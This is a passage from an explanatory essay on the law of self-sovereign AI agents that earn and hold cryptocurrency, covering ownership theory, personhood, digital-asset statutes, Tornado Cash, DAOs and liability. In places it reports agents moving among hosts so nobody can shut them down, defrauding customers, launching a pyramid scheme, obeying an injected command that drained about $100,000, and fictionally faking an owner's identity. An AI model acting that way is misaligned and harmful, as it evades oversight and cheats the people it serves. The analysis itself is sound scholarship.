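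| Liability to have the asset taken for debt | Nothing, and a sealed key obstructs it | A way to collect, such as a bond or an insurer |
| Return of the asset when lesser rights in it end | Automatic return, if a smart contract handles the loan | A duty to return it in other cases |

The agent's key lets it use the coins but helps little after something has gone wrong. Once a thief has moved the coins, the agent can't use the key to get them back, whereas an owner can still demand their return.

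An owner's creditors can normally get a court to take the owner's property. This is a problem for builders who present a sealed key as an unusually strong form of property, because money that no creditor can reach is less like ordinary property. A bond held by a third party, or an insurer who pays claims, could make up for creditors' inability to reach the money, and *Self-Sovereign Agent* suggests requiring one or the other. The developer could also write the program to pay any claim a court has approved.

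Recognition could start outside the courts. If a marketplace returned stolen coins at an agent's request, it would in practice be treating the agent as having a claim. An agent could also count as an owner of some kind without having every incident of ownership. Honoré didn't think each one was necessary, and philosophers disagree about which entitlements are essential to property, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property* explains. A victim or a creditor therefore learns very little from the label "owner" until someone specifies which incidents come with it.

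### Whether rights protect choices or interests

People could start treating an agent as an owner at any time. Whether they would owe the agent that treatment depends on what rights are for, and the two main theories give different reasons to doubt that they would.

On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty. H. L. A. Hart, its best-known modern defender, called the holder a "small-scale sovereign". Suppose a customer owes the subtitle agent $20. The agent can send a reminder or cancel the invoice, so it appears to have this kind of control. But a ten-line script that cancels every debt under a dollar has some of this control too. A will theorist who wants to exclude the script has to require a choice made for reasons the holder can weigh. The subtitle agent can consider whether a debt is worth chasing but can't reconsider whether to want money at all,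 so it would qualify only if choosing how to pursue a goal is enough.

On the interest theory, of which the philosopher Joseph Raz gave a well-known version, a right protects some part of its holder's well-being that is important enough to put other people under a duty. Having a goal isn't obviously enough to give something well-being. A thermostat has a target temperature, but a cold room isn't bad for the thermostat. If nothing can go well or badly for the subtitle agent, then losing the $600 harms only its customers or its developer, and only they may have a complaint against the thief.

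The theories differ on newborn babies, who have interests but make no considered choices. The will theory does not easily explain why babies have rights, and many philosophers regard this as its main weakness. An agent that could deliberate about its ends but had no interests could have rights under the will theory, but the interest theory would give it none for its own sake.

The interest theory also has difficulty explaining trustees' rights over money they hold for other people's benefit. A natural solution is to justify those rights by the beneficiaries' interests. An agent without interests could then hold property too, provided that this served someone who had interests. Neither theory gives much support for the subtitle agent, as described, owning property on its own account, but both leave room for formal ownership that serves people.

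### Owners that already aren't people

Much of the world's property already belongs to owners of this formal kind, called legal persons, which the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in their own names. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes the legal persons that law creates from those it recognises. A company exists because of a legal act and a court can dissolve it, whereas a human being exists independently of the law, which acknowledges rights that rest on what that person is. Most comparisons between AI agents and existing non-human owners concern the created kind.

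| Owner | Who acts for it | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Directors and employees | Shareholders, once creditors have their money |
| Foundation | A board | The people or causes in its charter |
| Hindu deity | A human manager of the temple's property | Worshippers and, in their view, the deity |
| River with legal personhood | Human guardians | The communities attached to the river and, on some views, the river |
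| Roman master who owned a peculium | The slave who managed it | The master, and in practice often the slave |

Alexander and colleagues argue that the legal person associated with a river is an organisation of people with rights and duties concerning the river, not the river itself. They reason that a parliament can create or abolish a legal person by decree, which it can't do to a river. They interpret the property of Hindu deities similarly, as a way to make some people caretakers who can sue on an idol's behalf. By the same reasoning, a company that someone sets up around an agent would own the money, and the agent would be its manager.

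Not everyone would accept this description. A worshipper may believe the temple's land really belongs to the god. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that the law on rivers includes no claim that a river is conscious, and that in Māori legal thought the relationship with a river carries its own obligations. Even on these views, a human still has to sign the legal documents.

The peculium, a fund that a Roman master let a slave manage and trade with, is the closest match to an agent's wallet. Slaves couldn't own anything under Roman law, so the fund belonged to the master, who could take it back. People who dealt with the slave could sue the master, generally for up to the value of the fund minus what the slave owed him. If the subtitle agent's $600 were a peculium and the agent owed its developer $200, a customer who lost $1,000 could collect at most $400.

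Roman slaves sometimes bought their freedom with the peculium, a fund they managed but their master legally owned. Custom gave them something like the ownership that the law denied them. The arrangement was unjust because slaves had interests, and the law put somebody else's claim to their earnings above those interests. If an AI agent has no interests, it can manage a fund for somebody else without being wronged.

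### An owner with nobody behind it

In each precedent, a human owns the property, acts for the owner or benefits from the property, and humans usually fill more than one of these roles. An agent that manages its own money needs no human manager. If it also spends its whole surplus on staying online, no investor or charity receives anything, although customers still benefit from the subtitles it makes.

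*Human Indignity* (2018) describes a proposed route to such an arrangement. It reports work by the law professors Shawn Bayern and Lynn LoPucki on putting an algorithm in charge of a limited liability company, so that the company's rights become, in effect, the algorithm's. But controlling a company's assets is different from owning them. A finance director who alone can use a company's bank account doesn't own the balance, and if she spends it on herself, the shareholders can object. A company with an algorithm in charge and no human members would be unusual because nobody would be in a position to object to how the algorithm spent the money.

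Alexander and colleagues hold that created persons must ultimately be associated with groups of recognised persons. On that view, a company run by an algorithm for nobody's benefit lacks what gives company law its purpose. Common-law courts have had a similar worry about private trusts with a purpose but no beneficiary, because nobody could ask a court to enforce them.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* uses maritime law as a model for making an ownerless agent, such as a self-funding AI that outlives its creator, answerable for harm. A ship's owner can be as hard to reach as that AI's creator, behind a chain of shell companies abroad, so maritime law lets a claimant proceed against the vessel.

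Alexander and colleagues interpret such proceedings differently. They note that courts have heard cases against casks of wine without holding the wine responsible for anything. Naming the object lets a court decide what happens to property whose owner is absent. This interpretation seems to fit ownership better, because a ship doesn't own anything, yet the court can sell it to pay the claimant. Similarly, a court could pay victims from an agent's wallet without first deciding that the agent owns the funds. The difficulty is that a ship eventually has to enter a port, where officials can detain it, while ether under a sealed key may never come into anyone's possession.

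An agent with no human representatives is therefore a new case. Novelty alone is not a reason to deny it ownership, since companies were also new once. But companies and rivers show only that an owner needn't be human. Anyone who cites them to support letting the agent own things still has to explain what the ownership is for when no human acts for the agent or benefits.

### Whether property can own property

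An agent's code and hardware already belong to someone, so it may seem that whatever the agent acquires belongs to its owner, just as apples belong to whoever owns the tree.

Companies suggest otherwise, because shareholders own the company while the company owns its factories. Strictly speaking, shareholders own shares, which don't entitle them to take the company's machines. In Hohfeld's terms, the company has an immunity against its shareholders. They can get at its assets only through set procedures, such as a dividend or winding up the company, both of which protect creditors. A Roman slave had no such immunity against the master. So a thing that somebody owns can own property, but only if its owner isn't free to take that property at will.

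A sealed key may make the developer unable to take the agent's money. That is not an immunity, because the developer might still be entitled to the money, in which case finding a way around the enclave would not be wrong. An immunity would require something that binds the developer, such as a contract with the agent's customers or investors.

A developer could also get around an agent's ownership by deleting the agent. If the developer may lawfully do this at any time and then receives whatever the agent leaves behind, the agent's ownership would last only as long as the developer allowed. Shareholders can end a company too, but rules determine who gets its money and in what order. An agent would need similar rules before its ownership gave it much protection against the developer.

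### Which copy owns the money

Suppose the subtitle agent copies itself, its memory and its key to a second server. Each copy can sign for the whole $600. If both try to spend it, the network accepts whichever payment it processes first, so having the key doesn't establish which copy was entitled to the money. Giving each copy its own wallet prevents this conflict, but somebody still has to decide how to divide the money.

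If the original keeps everything, an agent loses its money every time it changes host, because software moves to a new server by copying itself there and deleting the old version. Equal shares avoid this, but they give each copy $300, or $60 if there are ten, and let a copy made by accident claim as much as the one that did the work.

The underlying problem is deciding what counts as one agent. According to *This Is So Claude!* (2026), Douglas and colleagues distinguish six coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's self and test whether models can adopt them. The table shows what each boundary would imply for the $600.

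| Boundary | Who would own the $600 after copying | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model, wherever it runs | A rival's agent on the same model would be the same owner |
| Instance | Each running copy, separately | Someone has to divide the money |
| Collective | All the copies together | They may come to disagree |
| Lineage | A succession of versions | Two branches may both claim to be the successor |
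| Character | Whatever has the same personality | Others can imitate a personality |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its memory, tools and setting | Copying the whole setup brings the puzzle back |

Research on the internal workings of models may not settle the choice. *This Is So Claude!* discusses Beckmann and Butlin, who connect the question to patterns of internal activity associated with a persona. They consider one view in which a candidate mind is a persona within a single running instance, and another in which it is all the instances of a model that share the persona. *This Is So Claude!* objects that finding a way to turn a trait such as sycophancy up or down doesn't show where one AI mind ends and another begins.

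Beckmann and Butlin also defend the view that changing the model ends the instance, even if the user's conversation continues. An agent that switches suppliers to avoid a shutdown becomes harder to stop. But if the instance owned the $600, then on this view the owner no longer exists after the switch, and the money needs a new owner.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, approach the problem through incentives. They imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, whom nobody can tell apart, and suppose that Anna is blamed for whatever either twin does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If the twins don't mind which of them prospers, Anna can confess to what Betty did and give Betty her assets before anyone seizes them. Arbel and colleagues conclude that the law should treat agents with separate goals as separate and agents with a common goal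 as one.

Suppose two copies of an agent share a goal and hold $300 each. One cheats a customer, sends its $300 to the other and shuts down. If the copies are separate owners, the customer can recover nothing from the one that cheated, and the copies' shared project has lost nothing. If they are one owner, the customer can claim from the remaining copy. But copies' goals can diverge. Spore.fun's Adam and Eve gave opposite answers about their offspring after about two weeks apart. If two copies no longer share a goal, taking money from one for the other's fraud does not deter fraud.

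Because an agent's goals are hard to discern, Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, with human owners and AI managers. The corporation holds the property, and an AI can act for it only with a secure digital certificate. Managers would have a strong reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals, because an AI with different goals could squander the assets. Corporations whose managers chose badly would run out of money, so over time each surviving corporation should pursue a fairly coherent set of goals.

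Under this proposal, the corporation is the owner instead of any AI, so copying a manager doesn't divide the corporation's money. This answers the copying puzzle, but a thief could copy the certificate too, and a court would still have to separate authorised use from theft. Hu and Rong object that an A-corp's human owners might have to pay for the acts of a system they can't change or stop.

### Reasons to let agents own, and to refuse

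Lawrence Solum's 1992 article *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* is an early source for the view that ownership is a legal convenience. He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, and treated this largely as a practical matter of whether it could do the job and answer for mistakes. Taken to its limit, this approach lets the law make anything an owner if that is useful. More recently, Arbel and colleagues have argued that it might be useful to let AIs own things, because an AI that pursues goals needs resources, so the threat of losing them can influence its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious.

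How much influence the threat has depends on how much the agent stands to lose. Suppose an agent has savings of S and can gain G from a fraud, and that it loses everything if someone catches it. If it cares only about its expected balance, the fraud pays when the chance of getting caught is below

G / (S + G)

To deter an agent that would gain $500 and has $600 in savings, the chance of capture must be about 45%. With savings of only $60 it rises to 89%, and with $5,000 it falls to 9%. This calculation leaves out future earnings, which would give an agent more to lose. Still, competition that keeps agents poor would make them hard to deter, and richer agents, which have the most to lose, can spend the most on avoiding capture.

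In *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against making AI systems legal persons. They see no moral need for it and warn that people would use such persons to escape liability. A developer could leave $600 in the agent's name, withdraw anything above that every month, and direct anyone with a $10,000 loss to the agent. *Self-Sovereign Agent* raises the same concern. It discusses a limited kind of personhood but proposes that the people who enable an agent, or profit from it, remain liable as well.

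Courts can already hold the people who control a company responsible for what it does, so the danger of a developer hiding behind an agent depends partly on how well courts would do the same for agents. The argument for refusing to let agents own property is strongest when a person is taking the profits. When nobody is, there is no hidden developer for refusal to protect victims from, but refusal also does victims little harm, provided that a court can seize the money without an owner to sue, as it can with a ship.

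The case would change if an AI had interests. Arbel and colleagues keep this moral argument separate from their practical one. But having interests doesn't automatically bring a right to own. Alexander and colleagues note that animal welfare laws protect animals while classifying them as objects. An AI that had to buy its own computing might need money as an animal needs food, which would be a reason to let it keep enough to run. But if every copy had a claim to its running costs, an agent could increase what people owed it by copying itself.

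Alexander and colleagues tentatively favour recognising some hypothetical future AI systems as persons in their own right, to keep the law coherent, if those systems are sufficiently like humans and distinct from one another. They would still treat the systems of 2025 as objects. Personhood of this kind would be much harder to withdraw than a company's registration, because it would depend on what the AI is rather than on what is convenient for other people.

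A builder may want an agent to own its earnings for moral reasons. If the agent's interests are weighty enough to justify that ownership, someone also has to justify fixing its goal in advance and sealing it in an enclave to earn for other people.

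## Finding who owns the funds in law and who answers for harm

A customer who loses money to the subtitle agent needs someone to sue and property that officials can seize to pay the claim. A court would look for a legal person behind the wallet, decide who owns the coins and who is liable for the loss, and then find out whether anyone can enforce its judgment. The developer may be easy to find but have no money, while the agent's wallet may hold plenty that no official can seize.

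### Looking for a person

According to *Self-Sovereign Agent*, legal systems don't currently recognise AI software as an independent legal actor, and liability usually falls on developers, deployers or operators. It cites a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability suit go forward against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. The judge did not decide whether the developers were liable. In a smaller Canadian case in 2024, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was responsible for the wrong advice it gave a passenger. The tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay.

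Some American states have passed laws against legal personhood for AI. Idaho barred it in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah prohibited government bodies from recognising AI as a person in 2024. None of these laws settles who owns the money an agent earns. House Bill 469, introduced in Ohio in 2025, would settle this. It would bar AI systems from owning property and assign their assets to the people or organisations responsible for them.

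In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". The Commission never proposed this, and by 2020 the Parliament had taken the position that AI systems have no legal personality.

So the investigator has to find a human being or an organisation. The address that first funded the wallet may lead to an exchange that knows its customer's name, and the host may have an invoice. If the person stays anonymous, a court may still allow a claimant to start the case. Hu and Rong mention courts that have experimented with serving legal papers on unknown blockchain users by sending a token to their address, though the claimant still doesn't know who received the papers.

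*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that enforcement requires evidence of the responsible person, the authority and the act, and that this evidence isn't available after an agent has acted unless agents are registered. This seems too strong, since Andy Ayrey publicly announced that he managed Truth Terminal's wallet. But knowing who is responsible isn't always enough for enforcement. The paper also discusses Robodebt, an Australian scheme that used an unlawful averaging method to raise debts against welfare recipients. The government was known to run the scheme, but it kept no records that recipients could use to check a decision.

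### What a private key proves in court

The Uniform Commercial Code is a model statute on sales, loans and payments that American states enact with small variations. Amendments from 2022 added Article 12, on "controllable electronic records", which include cryptocurrencies. New York's governor signed the amendments on 5 December 2025 (Cleary Gottlieb, 2025), and they took effect there on 3 June 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New York Enacts 2022 UCC Amendments Creating New Regime for Digital Assets* (2025) reports that 32 other states and the District of Columbia had already enacted them.

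Article 12 attaches legal consequences to control. Under the test in the New York State Senate's *Control of Controllable Electronic Record*, a person has control of a coin if the system gives that person

- the power to enjoy substantially all the benefit of it,
- the exclusive power to keep others from that benefit and to transfer control, and
- a ready way to identify itself as the holder of these powers, for which a cryptographic key is enough.

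A sealed key fits this description, except that the powers have to belong to a person. The New York State Senate's text of the code defines "person" as an individual, a corporation, a trust, a partnership, a government body or "any other legal or commercial entity". A builder would have only a weak argument that a trading agent is a commercial entity, because everything else on the list is a human being or an organisation that the law already recognises.

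The agent's developer may have control instead. If the wallet is a smart contract that lets her replace the agent's key, she can take the coins whenever she likes. The statute allows for programmed rules that transfer control, so the agent's spending rules wouldn't necessarily defeat her claim. It also lets someone have control through another person who acknowledges holding the coins for them, but an agent can't fill that role because it isn't a person. If nobody can extract the key or update the code, perhaps no person has control.

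The coins would still have an owner, because legal ownership is separate from control. Under the New York State Senate's *Rights in Controllable Account, Controllable Electronic Record, and Controllable Payment Intangible*, other law mostly determines who acquires rights in a coin. A developer who owned the agent and its starting money would have a strong claim to what it earned, unless she had given up that claim, for example in a contract with investors.

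Control matters most to whoever receives the coins next, because a buyer who obtains control for value, in good faith and without notice of anyone's property claim takes the coins free of such claims. This is an exception to the principle that a buyer can't get ownership from a thief. Suppose the subtitle agent cheats a customer out of $500 and spends $168 of it on a week's running costs. Suppliers who knew nothing of the fraud could keep the $168. The customer's property claim would cover only the $332 still at the agent's address, and next week's bills would reduce that too.

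The UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, dated 2 December 2025, provides that a thing can be an object of personal property rights even if it is neither "a thing in possession", such as a bicycle, nor "a thing in action", such as a debt. According to the Law Commission's *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent*, this confirms the direction English courts had already taken and removes remaining uncertainty. The Act concerns what people can own, so it would help a customer argue that stolen coins still belong to them, but it doesn't help an agent claim to own anything.

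### Whose promise it was

Most customers have a contract, which needs two parties but can be formed without anyone paying attention. Ohio's electronic transactions statute, reproduced in Trellis' *Automated transaction contracts terms*, accepts a contract formed by the parties' electronic agents "even if no individual was aware of" what the programs did. "Electronic agent" here means any program a party uses, including simple ones.

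To decide whom such a contract binds, a court can look to the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for trade law, adopted in July 2024. The UN General Assembly's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) was adopted in December without a vote. Under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL text, an automated system's action counts as the action of whoever the parties agreed on. If they agreed on nobody, it counts as that of the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this.

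The developer is therefore bound if the subtitle agent promises a refund she never considered, provided she is using the agent. This works well while she collects the surplus every Friday, but if she abandons the agent and nobody else uses it, the rule doesn't identify anyone as its user. A model law also has no force until a country enacts it. In its *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, the European Law Institute expects that to take time. The institute is working with UNCITRAL on contract terms that businesses could adopt in the meantime.

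### Tornado Cash

The best-known attempt to apply the law to code that nobody can stop concerns Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts on Ethereum that hides who paid whom and involves no AI. A user puts a fixed sum, such as one ether, into a pool and keeps a secret receipt. Later the user supplies a cryptographic proof that one of the deposits was theirs, without revealing which, and withdraws the same sum to a new address. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the pools.

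The US Treasury put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list in August 2022, saying criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including money stolen by North Korean hackers. The listing made it illegal for Americans to use the service. Hu and Rong cite a study by Cristodaro and colleagues, which found that transaction volumes fell sharply because intermediaries complied with the sanctions, while the contracts stayed intact on the blockchain.

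Six Tornado Cash users sued the Treasury over its sanctions. In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, decided on 26 November 2024, the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers under a statute that lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that the immutable pools were not property because nobody could own them or exclude others from them. Even the sanctioned hackers could go on using them. The ruling did not extend to contracts that somebody could still change. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list in March 2025.

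In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months. The court held the designers responsible for how Tornado Cash worked, whether or not it ran automatically. Pertsev appealed. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, another developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the charges of money laundering and breaking sanctions. Hu and Rong point out that Tornado Cash's pools went on processing transactions after Pertsev's conviction.

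### What carries over to an agent that decides

The Fifth Circuit's ruling is a poor basis for arguing that an agent's funds belong to nobody. The court considered pools that anyone could use and nobody could close, whereas an agent's funds can be moved only with a signature from one particular key, which excludes everyone without it. The court also did not hold that the coins inside the pools were ownerless. The ruling would be more relevant to an agent whose whole program ran as an immutable contract, but a language model runs on a server that someone owns.

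The prosecutions carry over better, though an agent that makes its own decisions complicates them. Tornado Cash has what Allen and colleagues call execution autonomy, but it can't decide anything. Its developers knew exactly what a pool would do, so the argument at trial was largely about what they knew of its users. If the subtitle agent began committing fraud on its own initiative, a prosecutor would have to prove that its developer knew about or intended the fraud, which may have surprised her.

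A civil claim for carelessness might be easier to prove, because the person who set up the agent could have told it to refuse certain work, keep money aside for refunds, or stop on receiving a court order. A language model can understand such an order, although Hu and Rong argue that rules fail against these systems because a rule needs an addressee who can understand it and respond. Whether the agent would comply depends on its objective. A court could punish a refusal only by acting against the agent's money, its machines or the people around it.

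### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern's 2014 argument for putting an algorithm in charge of a company relies on the limited liability company, a flexible American form whose members can write almost any rules they like into an operating agreement:

1. A person sets up such a company and is its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company will do whatever a certain program decides.
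3. She transfers the program and its money to the company.
4. She resigns, and the agreement provides that the company will continue without her.

The company is still a legal person, but a program now makes all its decisions. Under the uniform statute that many states base their law on, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern replied that this is a default rule, which an operating agreement can override. In case a court disagreed, he suggested setting up two companies, each the sole member of the other, and then having the human leave both.

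Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who has written on AI regulation, disputed this reading in 2019. He argued that the statutes for these companies assume throughout that a company has members, and that a judge who saw where the literal wording led would look for another interpretation. That seems likely. A drafting gap is a weak basis for a new type of owner, and a legislature could close it in one sentence. But Lynn LoPucki thought states would be slow to do so, because they compete for the fees companies pay and a company unwelcome in one state can move to another.

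Wyoming has come closest to openly accepting the idea. Its 2021 statute on decentralised organisations let a limited liability company be "algorithmically managed", but only if people could update its smart contracts. The statute also dissolves a company that takes no action for a year. So a builder who wants an agent that nobody can change would have had trouble using the law that seems most favourable.

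A memberless company would be easier to deal with than a bare agent in one respect. American states require a company to name someone who accepts legal papers on its behalf, so a cheated customer would at least know where to send the claim. But dissolving the company wouldn't switch off the program, and a judgment against it wouldn't give anyone access to the contents of an enclave. Hu and Rong raise a similar objection to the algorithmic corporation. They compare its human owners to a "moral crumple zone", a term for the person nearest a machine who takes the blame for what it does.

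### When people run the program together

Courts have also dealt with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token holders vote on how to run a set of smart contracts. Most never registered as companies, and some founders hoped this would leave regulators with nobody to sue.

The founders of bZeroX, a platform for trading cryptocurrency with borrowed money, handed control to such an organisation in 2021, later renamed Ooki DAO. The US derivatives regulator sued it in September 2022, delivering the papers through a help chat box on its website and a post in its online forum. A federal judge in California accepted this method of delivery and treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, which can be sued in its own name. Nobody appeared to defend it, so in June 2023 the court entered a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542 and ordered the website shut down.

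Lido DAO runs a service that pools ether to earn rewards for helping validate Ethereum. An investor who lost money on its token sued, and in November 2024 another federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Lido was a general partnership. Partners are personally liable for a partnership's debts, and the judge found that three large investment firms could plausibly be partners, though he dismissed the claims against a fourth. He rejected the idea that Lido was merely software, because the complaint described people making decisions and hiring staff. He was deciding only whether the case could proceed, so he assumed the complaint's factual claims were true.

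These cases could expose token holders who steer an agent together to liability. Spore.fun's holders voted on the traits of new agents, and if they also shared in the profits, a court might call them partners. Neither case would help a claimant against an agent that runs alone, because a partnership consists of people carrying on a business as co-owners, and a judge can't find one where there is only a program and its customers.

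### Testing the claim that nobody can answer

Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap" in 2004. People are normally responsible for what a machine does if they could foresee and control it. But a machine that learns may behave in ways its maker couldn't predict and its operator couldn't correct. It would then be unfair to blame either of them, which leaves nobody to blame.

Hu and Rong believe self-sovereign agents worsen the problem Matthias described. Matthias assumed that somebody involved could still switch the machine off, and that the difficulty was deciding whether to blame them. Hu and Rong's accountability gap and incapacitation gap can occur separately. An anonymous agent on a rented server has an accountability gap because nobody knows whom to blame. Tornado Cash has an incapacitation gap because its developers, though publicly known, couldn't stop it.

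The earlier paper *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?* (Hu, Rong and Tay, 2025) lists four "invalidities" of ordinary law when applied to such agents. The table compares them with the reply that whoever launches an agent or profits from it can still be liable.

| Invalidity | The claim | How far the reply meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial | On a borderless network, no single country's law fully applies | Several countries may each have authority over the developer, the machine or the customer, though the agent can move |
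| Technical | The design resists outside control | Liability doesn't require control of the agent, and many agents have a host who can stop them |
| Enforcement | Punishing the people who launched the agent may not stop it | Those people can still compensate victims, but the harm may continue |
| Accountability | The agent can't bear legal duties | A dog can't either, and its owner pays when it bites |

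*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) warns that a state's ability to regulate these agents shrinks as their "machine sovereignty" grows. It also describes large corporations already avoiding regulation in a similar way, by moving across borders while the agencies that pursue them stay small and divided, so the territorial problem is not entirely specific to agents.

Matthias's gap mainly concerns blame, and compensation often doesn't depend on blame. Many legal systems hold the keeper of a dangerous animal liable no matter how careful they were. Even if a developer can't predict which lie an agent will tell, she can predict that an agent told only to earn money will sometimes mislead a customer, and a court may hold her liable on that basis.

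Hu and Rong also find that the operators of each infrastructure layer have a good reason not to answer for what happens above it. Cable companies, for example, don't inspect traffic, and validators don't judge transactions. These reasons hold until somebody complains. A host that has received proof that a particular machine is running a fraud can no longer claim ignorance, even if it still can't see inside the enclave.

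They go too far in treating Tornado Cash as proof that deterrence fails. Imprisoning Pertsev couldn't alter a program that was already running, but deterrence is aimed at developers who haven't launched anything yet. Suppose one expects to make $10,000 from an agent and would owe $50,000 if it caused harm and a court held her liable. She has a financial reason not to launch it if she puts the chance of having to pay above 20%. A developer who expects to stay anonymous may put that chance at 2%. *Self-Sovereign Agent* adds that people who launch agents as experiments, or from ideology or malice, may not be deterred at all, particularly when launching is cheap.

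So the reply holds for an agent that pays somebody, because investigators can trace the payments and the recipient has something to lose. It fails for an agent that was released anonymously and keeps everything it earns. It also doesn't by itself stop any agent that is still doing damage.

### The developer dies

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* describes a hypothetical family that has a death certificate, a will and a court order but "no address to serve them to", because the father's agent is still trading. Nothing on a blockchain shows whether an owner is dead or just asleep.

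Suppose Marta, a developer in New York, launches the subtitle agent under her own name and dies when it holds $600. Nobody in her family knows about the agent. It goes on clearing $32 a week, and after 40 weeks it has $1,880. It then subtitles a training film for a company that makes medical pumps and gets a pump setting wrong in the subtitles. The company recalls the film at a cost of $10,000.

Because Marta is dead, a claim would be brought against her estate, through its executor. The estate probably owns the money too, because it received Marta's property when she died and a court would probably treat the later earnings as income from that property. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* compares agents like this one to wild animals, which belong to whoever captures them. The comparison is weak while the estate exists, and if Marta left no will and no relatives, her property would go to the state.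 In either case, a programmer who found a way into the wallet would be taking money that already had an owner.

Liability is the hardest part. The pump company made its contract 40 weeks after Marta died. A human agent's authority generally ends when the principal dies, or when the agent learns of the death. American agency law doesn't count a computer program as an agent in this sense. UNCITRAL's rule attributes the contract to the person who uses the system, but Marta was no longer using it. If her executor had found the agent and left it running for the income, the executor would be the obvious user, and executors who carry on a dead person's business can be personally liable for its debts.

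If nobody had found it, the company could instead ask for its fee back, since the estate has the fee and the company got nothing of value for it. It could also claim that Marta was careless to launch an agent that had no way to detect her death. Courts are cautious about such claims when the only loss is financial, so the company would have a better case if the wrong setting had injured a patient.

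Suppose the company wins the full $10,000. The wallet covers at most $1,880, and only if the stablecoin's issuer cooperates, because the key is sealed. The other $8,120 has to come from Marta's savings or her house. If the executor has already distributed these, the company may have to pursue the heirs, usually within a deadline and for no more than each received.

Suppose the agent can also move among several hosts, so that no single company can shut it down. The executor could pay the pump company but still be unable to prevent the agent's next mistake. Estates usually close within a year or two, so a later victim may find no executor and nothing left to collect. If Marta had instead launched the agent anonymously on one rented server, the host could switch it off as soon as someone identified the machine, but the pump company would have no estate to sue.

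### Agents designed to outlive someone

Marta's agent outlived her by accident, but *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* describes an agent designed to act for someone after they die. A person signs a will while alive, and once enough evidence of their death has accumulated, the agent takes over a treasury and carries out the will indefinitely. It spends no more than the treasury earns, so the money need not run out. Any sign of life from the person cancels the process. Visitors to the project's website can draft and rehearse such a will, but the designers don't activate any. One participant wanted the agent to touch up their photographs forever, and another hoped it could go on repaying people they had wronged.

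Current law probably wouldn't recognize the transfer. A gift in a will needs a recipient who can own it, and the agent can't, so the treasury would legally return to the estate. The code would deliver the coins to the agent anyway. The heirs would then have title to money that a program controls, and a court could confirm their title but couldn't get them the money. The design's background explains that lawyers have long resisted such arrangements for fear of letting the dead govern indefinitely, which is why common law limits how long a private trust can last.

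*Agent Inheritance Protocol* takes the opposite approach, also as fiction, with a standard that requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. Once the owner's death is proven, the heir can claim the agent. If nobody claims it, a vote chooses a steward or the agent passes to a common fund. The designers then attacked their own scheme and found that thieves could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, and that an automatic transfer on death would give an heir a motive for murder. In the last attack, an agent inherits itself by hiring people to pass identity checks for an owner who doesn't exist.

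That registration would not bind a court. An invented person can't own anything, so the dead owner's estate would keep its claim to the money. But somebody would first have to notice that the owner was missing, and the agent's paperwork would all be in order.

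## Choosing rules for agents that no one can override

A court hears about a self-sovereign agent only after somebody has lost money, and by then the person who launched it may be dead, anonymous or broke. Lawmakers, hosting companies and payment companies can act earlier. Writers on these agents have discussed five kinds of rule: forbidding the agents, requiring a responsible person behind each one, tolerating them if they carry an identifier, giving them a limited legal personality, and building limits into the systems the agents use. The rules differ in what they require, whom they can be enforced against, how they fail and who supports them.

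A hard case is useful for testing each rule. Suppose an agent has spent a year translating product leaflets for small shops at $5 each. It earns $200 a week, spends $168 and has saved $1,000 in ether. It runs a published model, moves among four hosts without help and signs with a key sealed in an enclave, so nobody acting alone can stop it or take its money. Nobody knows who launched it, and no customer has complained.

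### What cryptocurrency adds to the danger

Agents can also pay by card or from a customer's bank account, so a rule that singles out agents with cryptocurrency needs a justification. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes three ways such agents could cause harm that ordinary money doesn't make possible. In the paper's example, an operator tells an agent to increase its holdings, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract.

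They call the first route autonomy, meaning no bank can halt or reverse the payments, and the contract can keep collecting from victims after the agent has stopped. Anonymity makes it hard to trace the contract to the agent, or even to tell whether an agent or a person wrote it, so nobody can measure how common such schemes are. Automaticity means a contract pays anyone who meets its conditions, which lets the agent recruit strangers who have no reason to trust it. Some of these strangers, such as companies that sell computing, may not know their customer is an agent.

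Mistakes are also harder to undo. An agent named Lobstar Wilde sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of the intended $100 tip. An attacker injected a command that made another agent, AIxbt, send about $100,000 in ether. A bank might have reversed either payment.

Marino and Juels concede that exchanges, stablecoin issuers and the public record of transactions can all weaken these effects. They also anticipate the objection that these are old blockchain crimes committed by a new kind of offender, and reply that agents work at a larger scale, make mistakes and may drift from what people intended. These differences are a good reason to expect more such contracts. But a fraudulent contract is equally hard to stop whoever wrote it, so a rule against unstoppable contracts should cover human authors too.

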